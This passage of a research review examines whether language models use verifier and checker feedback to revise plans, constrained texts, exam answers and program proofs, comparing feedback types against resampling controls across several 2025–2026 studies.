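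Two other controlled comparisons found almost no benefit from feedback. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared real with placebo feedback for models that write software tests. Real feedback scored 0.13 points higher than the placebo for one model and 0.50 points lower for another, both well within the margin of error, though the placebo still included coarse signals of progress. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), which concerns numerical methods, the verifier accepted refinements made after a failed proposal at nearly the same rate as fresh proposals (20 of 42 and 25 of 55).

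Feedback can even make results much worse. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) describes an auditing task in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Independent draws succeeded in 59.0% of cases, a loop with dummy feedback in 49.3%, and a loop with real external feedback in 27.1%, about the same as a single draw. The audit was about completeness, so feedback about correctness may have pushed the models towards the wrong goal.

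Larger models do somewhat better with feedback. Arimbur (2026, *How Many Tries Does It Take?*) gave four models five attempts at each of 164 Python problems. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 79.9% with fresh samples and 76.8% by repairing failed attempts. Repair was two to four percentage points better for two of the larger models and tied with fresh sampling for the third. Arimbur acknowledges that the test isn't clean, because the repairs always used the model's most probable output while the fresh samples used random variation.

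Retrying without feedback also helps little when a model keeps giving equivalent answers. On the robot planning tasks in *VIKI-R* (2025), GPT-4o solved 18.4% with one attempt, 18.7% with six independent attempts, and 22.3% with six attempts with feedback. Nearly all of this small gain came from the feedback, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from tests of 16 frontier models on seven benchmarks. On one set of 28 specialist reasoning tasks, independent attempts never solved more than about 14%, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 reached 50% within five attempts with feedback. That gap is far too big for retrying to explain. But the feedback on these tasks came from another language model acting as critic, and some of the critics in the study could see the grading rubric. Those critics tended to help much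 more. A critic that has seen the rubric can pass on part of the answer, which a verdict of only right or wrong can't do.

The feedback in the coding experiments was closer to that of an ordinary checker, although the test messages could include the expected output. On 40 programming tasks, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart when given five independent attempts, and 51.7 points apart when given five attempts with details of the failed tests. Models with fairly similar scores without feedback can therefore differ widely in how well they use it.

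Results on planning puzzles are more mixed for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models on the sliding-tile 8-puzzle without letting them run code. After a failure, the models got three more attempts with either no feedback, a description of the error, or that description plus the length of the shortest solution. Feedback helped some combinations of model and prompt, notably GPT-5-Thinking with the extra hint, but no approach was best for every model. Even the attempts without feedback started from the last valid position the model had reached, so they used some of the checker's information and were not true resampling.

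The broad claim that feedback content hardly matters no longer holds, and GPT-4's Blocksworld results were already evidence against it. But a score that rises over several rounds of feedback is still not evidence that the model used the feedback, and small models often do better with fresh attempts on the same budget.

### The model guesses and the critics decide

Stechly and colleagues conclude that a language model is best used as a source of ideas, with a sound external checker to verify them. This fits a design that Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In an LLM-Modulo system, the model generates a complete candidate solution and external critics test it. If the candidate fails, the system prompts the model for another, with or without including the criticism.

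For Blocksworld, VAL can be the only critic because it checks everything that makes a plan valid. Practical problems rarely have such a checker. Stechly and colleagues expect real systems to use many partial critics instead, each testing the conditions it has information about, and to accept a candidate when it passes all of them. For a travel plan, one critic might check the total price and another the connection times. The accepted plan would satisfy both conditions but could still include a museum that is closed that day if no critic checks opening hours.

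The design doesn't need the model to judge its own work, which GPT-4 did badly in the experiments, and it can still gain from retries when the model ignores the criticism. But it can only succeed if the model proposes a correct plan. After 25 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4 with the sound checker had solved only 14% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles.

Filtering GPT-4's answers doesn't change the model. With 25 resamples, it solved 72% of the Blocksworld puzzles, but its first-try success rate was still about 40%. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), researchers went beyond filtering and trained a model on the plans that the same checker, VAL, accepted, then tested it on new planning problems. SAFE used a similar approach for Rust.

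## Models that get complete and correct feedback and still fail to fix their drafts

When a revision fails, either the feedback was poor or the model used it poorly. The GPT-4 experiments could not fully separate these causes. In one of them, the checker rejected a correct expression because of its format and gave no useful reason. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out poor feedback by choosing tasks for which a short program could list every remaining fault in a draft. Given these complete and correct lists, some of their 19 models fixed nearly every draft and others fixed almost none.

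### Nineteen models and an exact checker

Each task requires a text that meets conditions a program can test. There are three kinds of task, with 480 of each. An *exact-length* task requires a precise number of words, between 10 and 500, and the text must include three to five given words or phrases. A *lexical* task requires particular words, sometimes at set positions or at the ends of sentences. A *compositional* task sets the number of sentences and either forbids certain words or limits the length of each sentence.

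If the first draft fails, the model gets a list of everything wrong with it. On an exact-length task, the list includes the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model then has up to eight revisions, with the earlier drafts and feedback still in the prompt. A run succeeds only if a single draft meets all the conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that eight of the models solved on the first draft and within eight revisions.

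| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 |
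| Qwen3 8B | 1.9 → 9.6 | 26.7 → 35.4 | 59.2 → 69.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 |

Averaged over the three kinds of task, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Model size doesn't explain the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, averaged 75.8%, higher than Qwen3 32B and four of the seven models that the researchers reached through an API, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

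The study did not test independent drafts without feedback, but the first-draft scores give a rough estimate of how they would do. At GPT-5.6 Sol's first-draft success rate of 5.2%, nine independent drafts would solve at most 38% of the exact-length tasks, and fewer if some tasks are harder than others. With feedback, it solved 99.6% in nine drafts, so most of its gain must come from the feedback. The same is true of Llama 3.1 8B, whose limit would be 27%. For Qwen3 8B, the limit is 16% and it finished at 9.6%, so nine independent drafts might have done just as well.

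Even GPT-5.6 Sol improves only by revising its drafts. After 480 exact-length tasks, its first draft for the next one would still have about a 5% chance of being right.

### Different models revising the same draft

The weaker models might have failed because they started from worse drafts. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues had models revise each other's first drafts on 240 of the exact-length tasks. They paired Llama 3.1 8B with three models of similar size. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

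| Other model | Llama's draft, Llama revises | Llama's draft, other model revises | Other model's draft, Llama revises | Other model's draft, other model revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

Llama solved 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more tasks than the other model when both started from identical drafts. It made little difference which model had written the draft, so the gap comes from how the models revise. Llama did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own, though that could be chance.

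### Requested and actual changes in length

Responses to length feedback are easy to measure. If the checker asks for five more words, we can count how many the model added. The researchers therefore held a draft fixed and varied only the target, so that the feedback asked for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. For each of ten models, they plotted the median change against the requested change to get a *response curve*. If a model revised perfectly, its curve would be a straight line on which the two changes are equal.

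The curves comparing requested and actual changes in length were closely matched between 24 texts and 48 new ones, so each model responds to feedback fairly consistently. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero for every request from ten words fewer to twenty words more. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when told to shorten a text, but it added too little when told to lengthen one. Gemma 2 9B came fairly close to the ideal line in both directions, yet it solved only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. The checker accepts only the exact count, and a model's median edit can be about right even when few of its edits are exactly right.

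Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had different effects on different models' edits. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, compared with 31% for the raw version. The tuned version of Qwen3 8B made the error larger in 14% of its edits, compared with 47% for the raw version, partly because it changed the length less often. Half of its edits left the word count unchanged, up from 36%.

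Jiang, Liu and colleagues also argue that the curves remain informative during ordinary revision runs. Predictions from a model's own curve were off by 15.5 words on average, a modest improvement on the 17.5 words for a curve pooled from all the models. But for six of the nine models in that comparison, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve. The curves therefore forecast whole runs poorly, although they describe single edits well.

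Missing the feedback is probably not why the models fail. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activations just before it wrote its revision, whether the draft was too long or too short. For the raw version of Llama, the classifier was right 90% of the time, although in a related test that model moved the length in the right direction only 25% of the time. The feedback includes the direction, so the classifier's accuracy shows only that the information was still present in the activations at that point, not that the model used it.

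### Drafts that come back

Most failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft, including 85% of the failed exact-length runs, 79% of the lexical ones and 90% of the compositional ones. Many models got stuck on one draft, and about half of the failed lexical runs and 71% of the failed compositional runs ended with the same draft three times in a row, even though the prompt correctly listed its errors each time. The solver in a counterexample loop can never repeat a rejected candidate. In a related failure, a model trained on Dafny programs returned empty edits after a failed proof.

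The way the models chose tokens can't explain much of the failure. The models the researchers ran themselves always chose the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely. But when the researchers reran three of those models on 60 tasks with random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84% instead of 83%, Gemma 2 9B solved 39% instead of 37%, and Qwen3 14B solved 13% instead of 18%.

Repetition also predicts later failure. Jiang, Liu and colleagues looked at exact-length runs that were still unsolved after four revisions. After adjusting for the current draft's distance from the target and other factors, they estimated that the odds of later success in a run with only repeats were about 5% of the odds in a run with none. This is a correlation, and unmeasured task difficulty could cause both the repeats and the failure.

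More revisions rarely help a stuck model. The researchers continued 144 failed runs up to the 32nd revision, and only 12 succeeded, ten of them Llama's. Another 19 ran out of room in the prompt.

### Deleting the earlier dialogue

By the time a model repeats itself, its prompt holds several similar drafts, and the model may be copying them. To test this, the researchers continued 203 exact-length runs twice each from a point where the model had just repeated a draft. One continuation kept the whole dialogue, while the other kept only the task, the current draft and the current feedback. The table gives the effect of deleting the rest of the dialogue, in percentage points.

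| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | GLM-4 9B (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft differs from all earlier ones | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit changes the length in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduces the length error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Run eventually succeeds | +10.8 | +5.0 |

The earlier dialogue held these models back. Without it, they escaped the repetition far more often, and their edits were better as well as different. But final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. The Llama gain is borderline significant (p = 0.064), and 65 of Llama's 83 runs without the dialogue still failed.

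The experiment separates three things that a rising score can conflate: being told about an error, making an edit that reduces it, and ending with a draft that meets every condition. The checker's report pointed out the error in both continuations. Deleting the dialogue made helpful edits much more common, but a model can improve a draft several times without meeting every condition. For example, a draft that goes from 12 words too long to 4 words too short has improved but still fails. Edits can also undo each other, since inserting a missing phrase changes the word count.

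Deleting the dialogue doesn't always help a model escape, either. In tests of three models on the lexical and compositional tasks, deleting it changed the escape rate by anywhere from −61 to +36 points, depending on the model and the task. The final success rate changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

Some of the falls occur because the model repeated itself at its first revision. Deleting the dialogue then recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and a model that always picks the most probable token will produce it again. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues excluded those runs, some of the effects on escape reversed.

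A developer who clears the conversation when a model gets stuck may therefore get a new draft, but usually not a correct one. The failed draft stays in the prompt, and the anchoring that Verma found in small coding models suggests that this draft is a large part of the problem. The length experiment didn't test removing the draft too, so it can't show whether starting over would have worked better.

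### Feedback friction on exam questions

In the word-count tasks, the feedback is almost an instruction. Most useful feedback is less direct, since a model can know that a step in a proof is wrong without knowing the right step. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied harder questions of this sort, though with less exact feedback. Five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and had up to ten more attempts after a wrong answer.

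The feedback came at three levels. At the lowest level, the model being tested was told only that its answer was wrong. At the middle level, it was given the correct answer, plus a worked solution if the dataset had one, and wrote a critique of its own answer. At the highest level, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique from the same information. A filter masked the final answer before the critique reached the tested model.

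Better feedback did help Llama 4 Maverick. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, it scored 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, 26.7 percentage points higher than with the verdict alone. Both conditions allowed the same number of rounds, so extra retries can't account for the difference. But the critic had seen the solution and, like some of the critics in *Seq@K*, could pass on part of it.

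The critiques could also be wrong. In one example, a homeowner with unpaid premiums wanted to recover her losses from an insurer. The critique steered the model towards saying that the insurer's duty to pay depended on the premiums, when the correct answer required saying that it did not.

To allow for mistakes in the feedback, the researchers compared each model with a *target accuracy*, the accuracy of an ideal model that successfully used all the feedback it got. They give no formula, but they seem to count an unsolved problem as solvable only if the feedback on it was good. If a model finished at 90% accuracy and bad feedback explained 30% of its failures, its target would be 97%.

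Every model levelled off below its target, usually after two to four rounds of quick improvement. The best models finished 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems still unsolved after ten rounds by cause, and it agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. The figures for each cause are percentages of those unsolved problems, and any remainder had other causes.

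| Questions | Resisted good feedback: Claude 3.7 | Resisted good feedback: with extended thinking | Poor feedback: Claude 3.7 | Poor feedback: with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

Saying that models "resisted" feedback may overstate some of these failures. A model that gets a good hint and still can't solve a competition problem may just find the problem too hard. On base-16 multiplication, no model got above 20% after ten rounds, even though the feedback could include all the intermediate products and mask only the final sum. That looks more like difficulty with unfamiliar arithmetic than resistance.

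One of the published examples of resistance to feedback is also doubtful. When asked which crop began the Green Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The critique prompted it to consider which crop really came first but gave no reason to doubt wheat, and the model answered wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so there is a good case for the model's answer.

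A model can restate a correction accurately and still repeat its error. Scout was asked for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner, and it answered 1/4 instead of 1/2. The critique correctly explained that the region's boundaries are slanted lines, so the region is not a smaller rectangle. When asked, Scout wrote that its understanding had changed and repeated the explanation accurately, but it then called the region a square and answered 1/4 again. In more than 95% of cases, the models wrote that they understood the feedback or had updated their view.

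The multiple-choice questions are probably the best evidence that models really do resist feedback. A model that never repeated a rejected option would get every four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knew nothing about the subject. But models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Even with ten rounds of the best feedback, Llama 4 Maverick finished at 96.5% on GPQA's four-option questions.

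Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations and rejected most of them.

- *Familiar subjects.* Models might hold on to answers about things they saw often in training. But the popularity of a subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, showed no consistent relation to accuracy after feedback.
- *Longer reasoning.* Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, though the six-digit problems are harder.
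- *Questions that defeat every model.* Of the five-digit multiplications that at least one of three Llama models got wrong, all three got fewer than 1% wrong. On AIME the overlap was 36%, so a few problems there may be hard for all of them.
- *High probability of the first answer.* The average probability a model gave to the words of its first answer didn't predict how much it would improve.

*Semantic entropy*, a different measure of confidence, did predict resistance. It is low when a model gives answers with the same meaning each time it is asked a question, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that these consistent answers were the hardest to correct. This fits the repeated drafts in the word-count study, since a model that nearly always gives one answer has few others to try. The measure only predicts resistance, and the researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

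They also tried to make the model's answers more varied. Raising the sampling temperature a little each round, which makes the output more random, barely helped. They got better results by drawing 25 answers per round, discarding any the model had already tried, and picking one of the rest at random. Excluding repeats in this way imposes from outside a rule that a counterexample loop has built in. Accuracy rose on every kind of question but stayed below the targets.

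### Whether stronger models outgrow the problem

The best models now nearly always fix their drafts when the task is a simple text constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished at about 99% or higher on all three kinds of task, including exact length, where their first drafts were almost always wrong. Failure to act on exact feedback is therefore not a limitation of language models in general. The models that resisted feedback in the 2025 study are well behind current ones, so its results are weak evidence of how a newer model would respond to the same critiques.

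A model that succeeds on one kind of task doesn't reliably succeed on another. Llama 3.1 8B solved 97% of the compositional tasks but only 51% of the lexical ones, though the feedback was equally complete on both. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved almost all the compositional tasks, 96% of the exact-length ones and 82% of the lexical ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 points higher than Qwen3.7 Plus on exact length but 22 points lower on the lexical tasks. The models' ranking changes with the kind of task, which suggests that using feedback isn't a single general skill.

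This makes it plausible that the difficulty moves to harder tasks as models improve, though the evidence is thin. On the specialist reasoning tasks in *Seq@K*, Claude Opus 4.7 still failed half the problems after five attempts with feedback. But the critic was another language model, so poor feedback may have caused some of the failures, and Opus may have been unable to solve other problems with any hint. Opus did far better on the equivalence proofs, where 97.5% of its final proofs were correct after verifier feedback.

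Neither of the two feedback studies combines hard problems with an exact checker. The word-count study has exact feedback, but the message usually makes the repair obvious. Correcting the exam answers takes reasoning, but a language model wrote the critiques. Program proofs come closer to this combination, because a verifier can identify exactly which step it failed to prove without showing what the programmer should write instead.

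## Program proofs: which checker messages help a model repair its work

When a verifier rejects a program proof, the program is often correct and the problem is in the annotations, usually a missing or faulty loop invariant. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in C, shortened here.

```
int a = 0;
for (int j = 1; j <= m; j++) {    // m is positive
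  if (unknown()) a++; else a--;
}
assert(-m <= a && a <= m);
```

The loop runs m times and moves a up or down by one each time, so a must end between −m and m. To prove this, the verifier needs an invariant that satisfies three *verification conditions*. The invariant must be true when the loop starts, it must still be true after a pass if it was true before, and it must imply the assertion when the loop ends.

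GPT-4o proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, that j ≥ 1 and that m > 0. This proposal is true and meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third. When the loop ends, the verifier can infer that j > m but not how much larger j is, so the limits on a are too loose. The proposal also needs to include j ≤ m + 1.

A bare rejection wouldn't show whether the program, the specification or one of the invariants was wrong. Naming the failed condition narrows this down by showing that the invariants are true but too weak. But when Li and colleagues gave the model this message, it replaced its first invariant with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which is just the assertion. The new draft was worse than the old one because the loop doesn't preserve this invariant. Another pass can raise a from m to m + 1.

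A counterexample to the third condition is a state that satisfies all the invariants after the loop but violates the assertion, such as m = 1, j = 5 and a = 4. The program can never reach this state, because when m = 1 the loop ends with j = 2. The state therefore reveals a gap in the invariants rather than a bug in the program. The invariants don't exclude j = 5, which points fairly directly to the missing bound.

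Other counterexamples call for the opposite repair, which is to weaken the invariant. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rust proof with the invariant sum[0] ≤ i. The verifier reported that the invariant did not hold before the loop, and an earlier repair system, AutoVerus, failed to fix the proof in 16 attempts. The counterexample is the state i = 0, sum[0] = 1. The program can start in this state because the array may hold anything before the first pass, so the invariant is false. The repaired invariant applies only when i > 0.

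### Naming the violated requirement

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports the largest measured effect of message content, although its task was answering questions rather than writing proofs. Each of the 65 questions describes the state of a kidney dialysis machine and asks which actions are mandatory. For example, if the dialysis fluid is at 43 °C during start-up, the machine must disconnect the dialyser, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each possible action true or false, and the solver Z3 checked the answer against a formal model of the machine's requirements. After a failure, Sonnet had up to five more attempts. The figures are percentages.

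| Feedback after a failed answer | First try correct | Correct in the end | Failed answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 55.4 | 12.1 |
| Generic rejection | 53.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 |
| Violated requirement | 46.2 | 80.0 | 59.4 |
| Violated requirement and counterexample | 46.2 | 98.5 | 97.1 |

The prompt already contained the relevant requirements in every condition, so naming the violated one only showed Sonnet which to reread. That was worth 21.5 percentage points over a generic rejection. The counterexample added another 18.5 points, or 12 questions. (The figures in the third row don't quite agree: a rise from 46.2% to 80.0% would mean that Sonnet repaired 63% of its failures.)

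The message with the counterexample nearly reveals the answer. It lists the conflicts with the previous answer, and when a field can only be true or false, the model can correct it by switching its value. A faulty invariant is harder to correct because it has many possible replacements. The 98.5% also measures agreement with a formal model that Sonnet itself wrote from the requirements.

Hall and Eiers ran Sonnet at temperature zero and started every call afresh, so a retry without feedback sent the same prompt and would mostly have returned the same answer. The condition without feedback therefore doesn't control for resampling, and independent drafts at a higher temperature might have scored well above 55.4%. But the two most informative messages were tested with the same number of rounds, so extra attempts can't explain the gap between their scores.

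### Counterexamples for Rust proofs

Verifiers often can't supply a readable counterexample. Verus, the Rust verifier, translates a program into low-level logic before calling its solver. For one short program that finds the largest number in an array, the translation produced a 7,083-line query. The solver returned "unknown" and produced a 3,130-line log. Yang and colleagues searched the log by hand and found a state with an array of 1,681 elements, most of them unspecified.

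Their system, ExVerus, instead has a language model write a small solver query in terms of the program's own variables. For the same program, the query assumed an array of length two, and the solver returned the array [−1, −1], position 1 and a running maximum of 0. The model can get the query wrong, so for invariant errors ExVerus inserts the returned values into a copy of the loop body and has Verus check that the invariant fails there.

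Besides showing the model the counterexamples, ExVerus asks it whether the program can reach those states. The answer determines whether to replace the invariant or strengthen it. The model then writes five candidate repairs, and for invariant errors the system keeps the one that rules out the most counterexamples. ExVerus runs up to ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of 146 proof tasks solved with ordinary error messages, with counterexamples but none of these additional steps, and with the full system.

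| Model | Error messages | Counterexamples | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.3 | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 46.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.2 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| o4-mini | 69.2 | 68.5 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 |

On these tasks, showing the model a counterexample was barely better than showing it the error message, and for two models it was slightly worse. On another set of 67 easier tasks translated from Dafny, counterexamples alone raised the share DeepSeek-V3.1 solved from 73.1% to 88.1%, and the rest of the system added nothing. On 68 harder tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 29.4% with either error messages or counterexamples, and 41.2% with the full system.

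Much of the benefit may come from using counterexamples to choose between drafts. As in counterexample-guided synthesis, a program checks the drafts against the counterexamples. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues took 187 proofs that each had one faulty invariant and allowed a single round of repair. When the system had one counterexample, 71% of the drafts that ruled it out passed Verus, compared with 25% of the others. Using ten counterexamples instead of one increased the number of repaired proofs only from 100 to 106.

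The main comparison has no resampling control, so the full system's advantage may partly come from extra drafts, since it can test five candidates per round. Yang and colleagues did rerun a coding agent without the new prompt on one difficult proof about cluster-management software. The agent failed both times without the prompt, but succeeded when the prompt told it to work out a counterexample first. This was a single task, and the agent wrote the counterexample itself.

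### Checking the model's argument

In the C example, Li and colleagues got a good repair by examining the model's reasoning. Their system, Loris, asked the model for a step-by-step proof of the condition that had failed. In one step, the model inferred j = m + 1 from j > m. A separate session translated the steps into logical implications, and a solver found this one invalid. The next message included the step and an explanation that j > m does not imply j = m + 1. The model then added the missing bound and kept its correct invariants.

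Li and colleagues ran Loris five times on each of 460 C programs. With GPT-4.1, Loris succeeded in 93.1% of runs, compared with 84.6% for LaM4Inv and 84.9% for Clause2Inv, which both return counterexamples. All three had the same limits of 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens per run. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Loris succeeded in 81.9% of runs, slightly below Clause2Inv's 82.6%.

These systems also differ in how they build invariants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker's message. On a second set of 50 programs with non-linear arithmetic, GPT-4.1 scored 83.2% with Loris, 76.0% with Clause2Inv and 38.8% with LaM4Inv. Clause2Inv and LaM4Inv both use counterexamples, but their scores differ by 37.2 percentage points, much more than Loris's 7.2-point lead over Clause2Inv.

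Li and colleagues' study also lacks a resampling control. GPT-4.1 succeeded only after feedback in 882 of its 2,141 successful runs. On 140 programs, all five first drafts failed but feedback led to a solution. Li and colleagues conclude that feedback was the only way to solve these programs, but a few more fresh drafts might have been enough. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a program on the first try, five first drafts will all fail 59% of the time.

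The messages can also be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found that 90 were faithful to the model's argument. A bad translation can cause a correct step to be flagged as wrong, which wastes a round. It can't get a false proof accepted, because the proof must still pass an ordinary verifier.

Sometimes the message was right and the model still made the wrong repair. In one program, a flag determines whether k stays at 0 or j stays equal to 2k + 2. The model's invariant stated that one of these two facts holds, but it also had to state which fact goes with which value of the flag. After the verifier reported that the loop did not preserve the invariant, the model weakened it to a statement about remainders modulo 4, or deleted it. The weaker invariant passed the check that had failed, but it could no longer prove the assertion.

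### Termination proofs with a retrying control

*Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) includes the control that the other studies lack. The models had to prove that a function always stops. Such a proof usually relies on a *measure*, a natural number that is computed from the function's arguments and gets smaller with every recursive call.

One of their functions takes two numbers, a and b, and calls itself with 3a and 2b as long as 0 < a < b. A suitable measure is 3b/a, rounded down. If a starts at 2 and b at 5, the measure takes the values 7, 5 and 3 before the function stops. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b found this measure in two of twenty attempts.

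After a failed attempt, the prompt contained one of four amounts of feedback, each including everything in the one before.

- *Nothing.* The model simply tries again.
- *The last attempt.* The model sees the measure it just proposed.
- *Admission errors.* These explain why the theorem prover, ACL2s, could not accept the measure as a valid definition. Typical causes are unbalanced parentheses and misused built-in functions.
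- *Verification errors.* These include a counterexample to the measure if ACL2s finds one, and otherwise details of the failed proof.

Medley and Manolios tested the last three with and without a history of earlier attempts. They gave the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B thirty minutes per problem, and compared the results by time and by number of queries. Comparing by queries matters because prompts without feedback are shorter, so a model can retry more often in the same time.

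Both models did best with verification errors and no history, by either count, so the content of the messages helped more than extra attempts alone. But for gpt-oss-120b, retrying with no feedback was among the four best configurations and beat several that gave the model more information. The models ran at temperature zero. Their answers still varied between runs, but a higher temperature would probably have made them vary more, which might have made retrying more effective.

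Models often did worse when given more information. Adding the history lowered the score of the best configuration, and gpt-oss-120b did better with just its last failed measure than with every earlier measure and its errors. The prover's full output, which a human user would see, was less useful than the selected errors. Including the earlier dialogue also hurt performance in the word-count experiments.

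A model may recall a counterexample and still not make a useful change. On some hard problems, gpt-oss-120b filled its context window with nearly identical reasoning. In one excerpt, it considers a measure containing the constant 3121, recalls that this fails for y = 1, and changes the constant to 3122. It recalls the same failure and goes on to 3123 and 3124.

Advice about strategy didn't help much either. To create new problems, Medley and Manolios joined two functions into one, with a flag to select between them. The sum of the two functions' measures works as a measure for the combined function. Explaining this in the prompt for ten difficult problems made no major difference. They got better results by having ACL2s split the function into separate loops, giving the model a loop that ACL2s could not handle, and using the model's measure as a hint for the whole proof. This method solved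 39% more problems than the model did alone.

### Short counterexamples and general rules

A faulty program usually fails on many inputs, and which one the model is shown affects the repair. In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with programs checked by running them, not by proof. They collected failing inputs for each program and compared showing the model the longest, the shortest or one of middle length, measured in tokens.

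Averaged over three models, the shortest input raised the success rate on easy competition problems by 13.2 percentage points, while the longest raised it by 9.1. The gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points on hard competition problems, and nearly equal, at 7.6 and 7.2, on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks. Choosing the input that ran fastest or executed the fewest lines worked almost as well as choosing the shortest.

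Jha and Seshia proved that using the smallest counterexamples doesn't change what a counterexample loop can eventually learn. Short inputs could plausibly help a language model more, because it has only a few attempts and has to work out from the text what the program did.

He and colleagues also compared two messages describing the same failure. One gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. The other described the general rule that the program had violated, for instance that a sorting function's output must never decrease. On hard competition problems, one round of repair raised the success rate from 28.1% to 32.0% with the first message and to 36.2% with the second. The model made one repair in each case, so the difference isn't due to retries. But the study had no resampling arm, so it is unclear how much of either gain would have come from generating a new program without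 feedback.

### Why the planning puzzles gave different results

In the study by Stechly and colleagues, detailed feedback did not help GPT-4 with graph colouring. One likely reason is that the feedback located the error, but fixing it could require changes to other parts of the colouring. If two connected points have the same colour, recolouring either may create a clash with another neighbour, and the real mistake may be an earlier choice elsewhere. In the C program, the model could add j ≤ m + 1 and keep everything it had already got right. Blocksworld, where feedback did help, is more like the C program in this respect.

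The model also has to be able to use the information, as GPT-4 could in ordinary Blocksworld but not in Mystery Blocksworld. In the program with the flag, the report identified the right invariant, but the model didn't split the cases as it needed to. Newer models may be better at this. Sonnet 4.6 is much more recent than the GPT-4 version in the planning study, so the two sets of results differ in the model as well as the task.

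Unlike the planning study, most of the program-proof studies have no resampling condition, so extra attempts alone may explain part of their gains over a first draft.

### Counting attempts in a Lean scaffold

The same problem affects Tan's pilot comparison in Lean, where the pass rate rose from 46.2% to 69.2%. In the simpler method, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a solution and could then repair it up to five times using Lean's messages.

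The more elaborate system, or scaffold, first tries to prove a theorem directly. If that fails, it prompts the model for a sketch containing smaller claims, tries to prove each one separately, and splits the difficult ones again. Lean then checks the reassembled proof. For example, direct repair had failed on a program that joins two arrays, but the scaffold separately proved that the result has the right length, that its first part matches the first array, and that the rest matches the second. A proof reviser decides whether to continue with a failed branch, change it, or abandon it.

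Tan also tested a version of direct repair in which the model could request diagnostics, inspect unfinished proofs and search Lean's library. The table includes two other task sets, VERINA and a sample from Dalek, a verified cryptography library.

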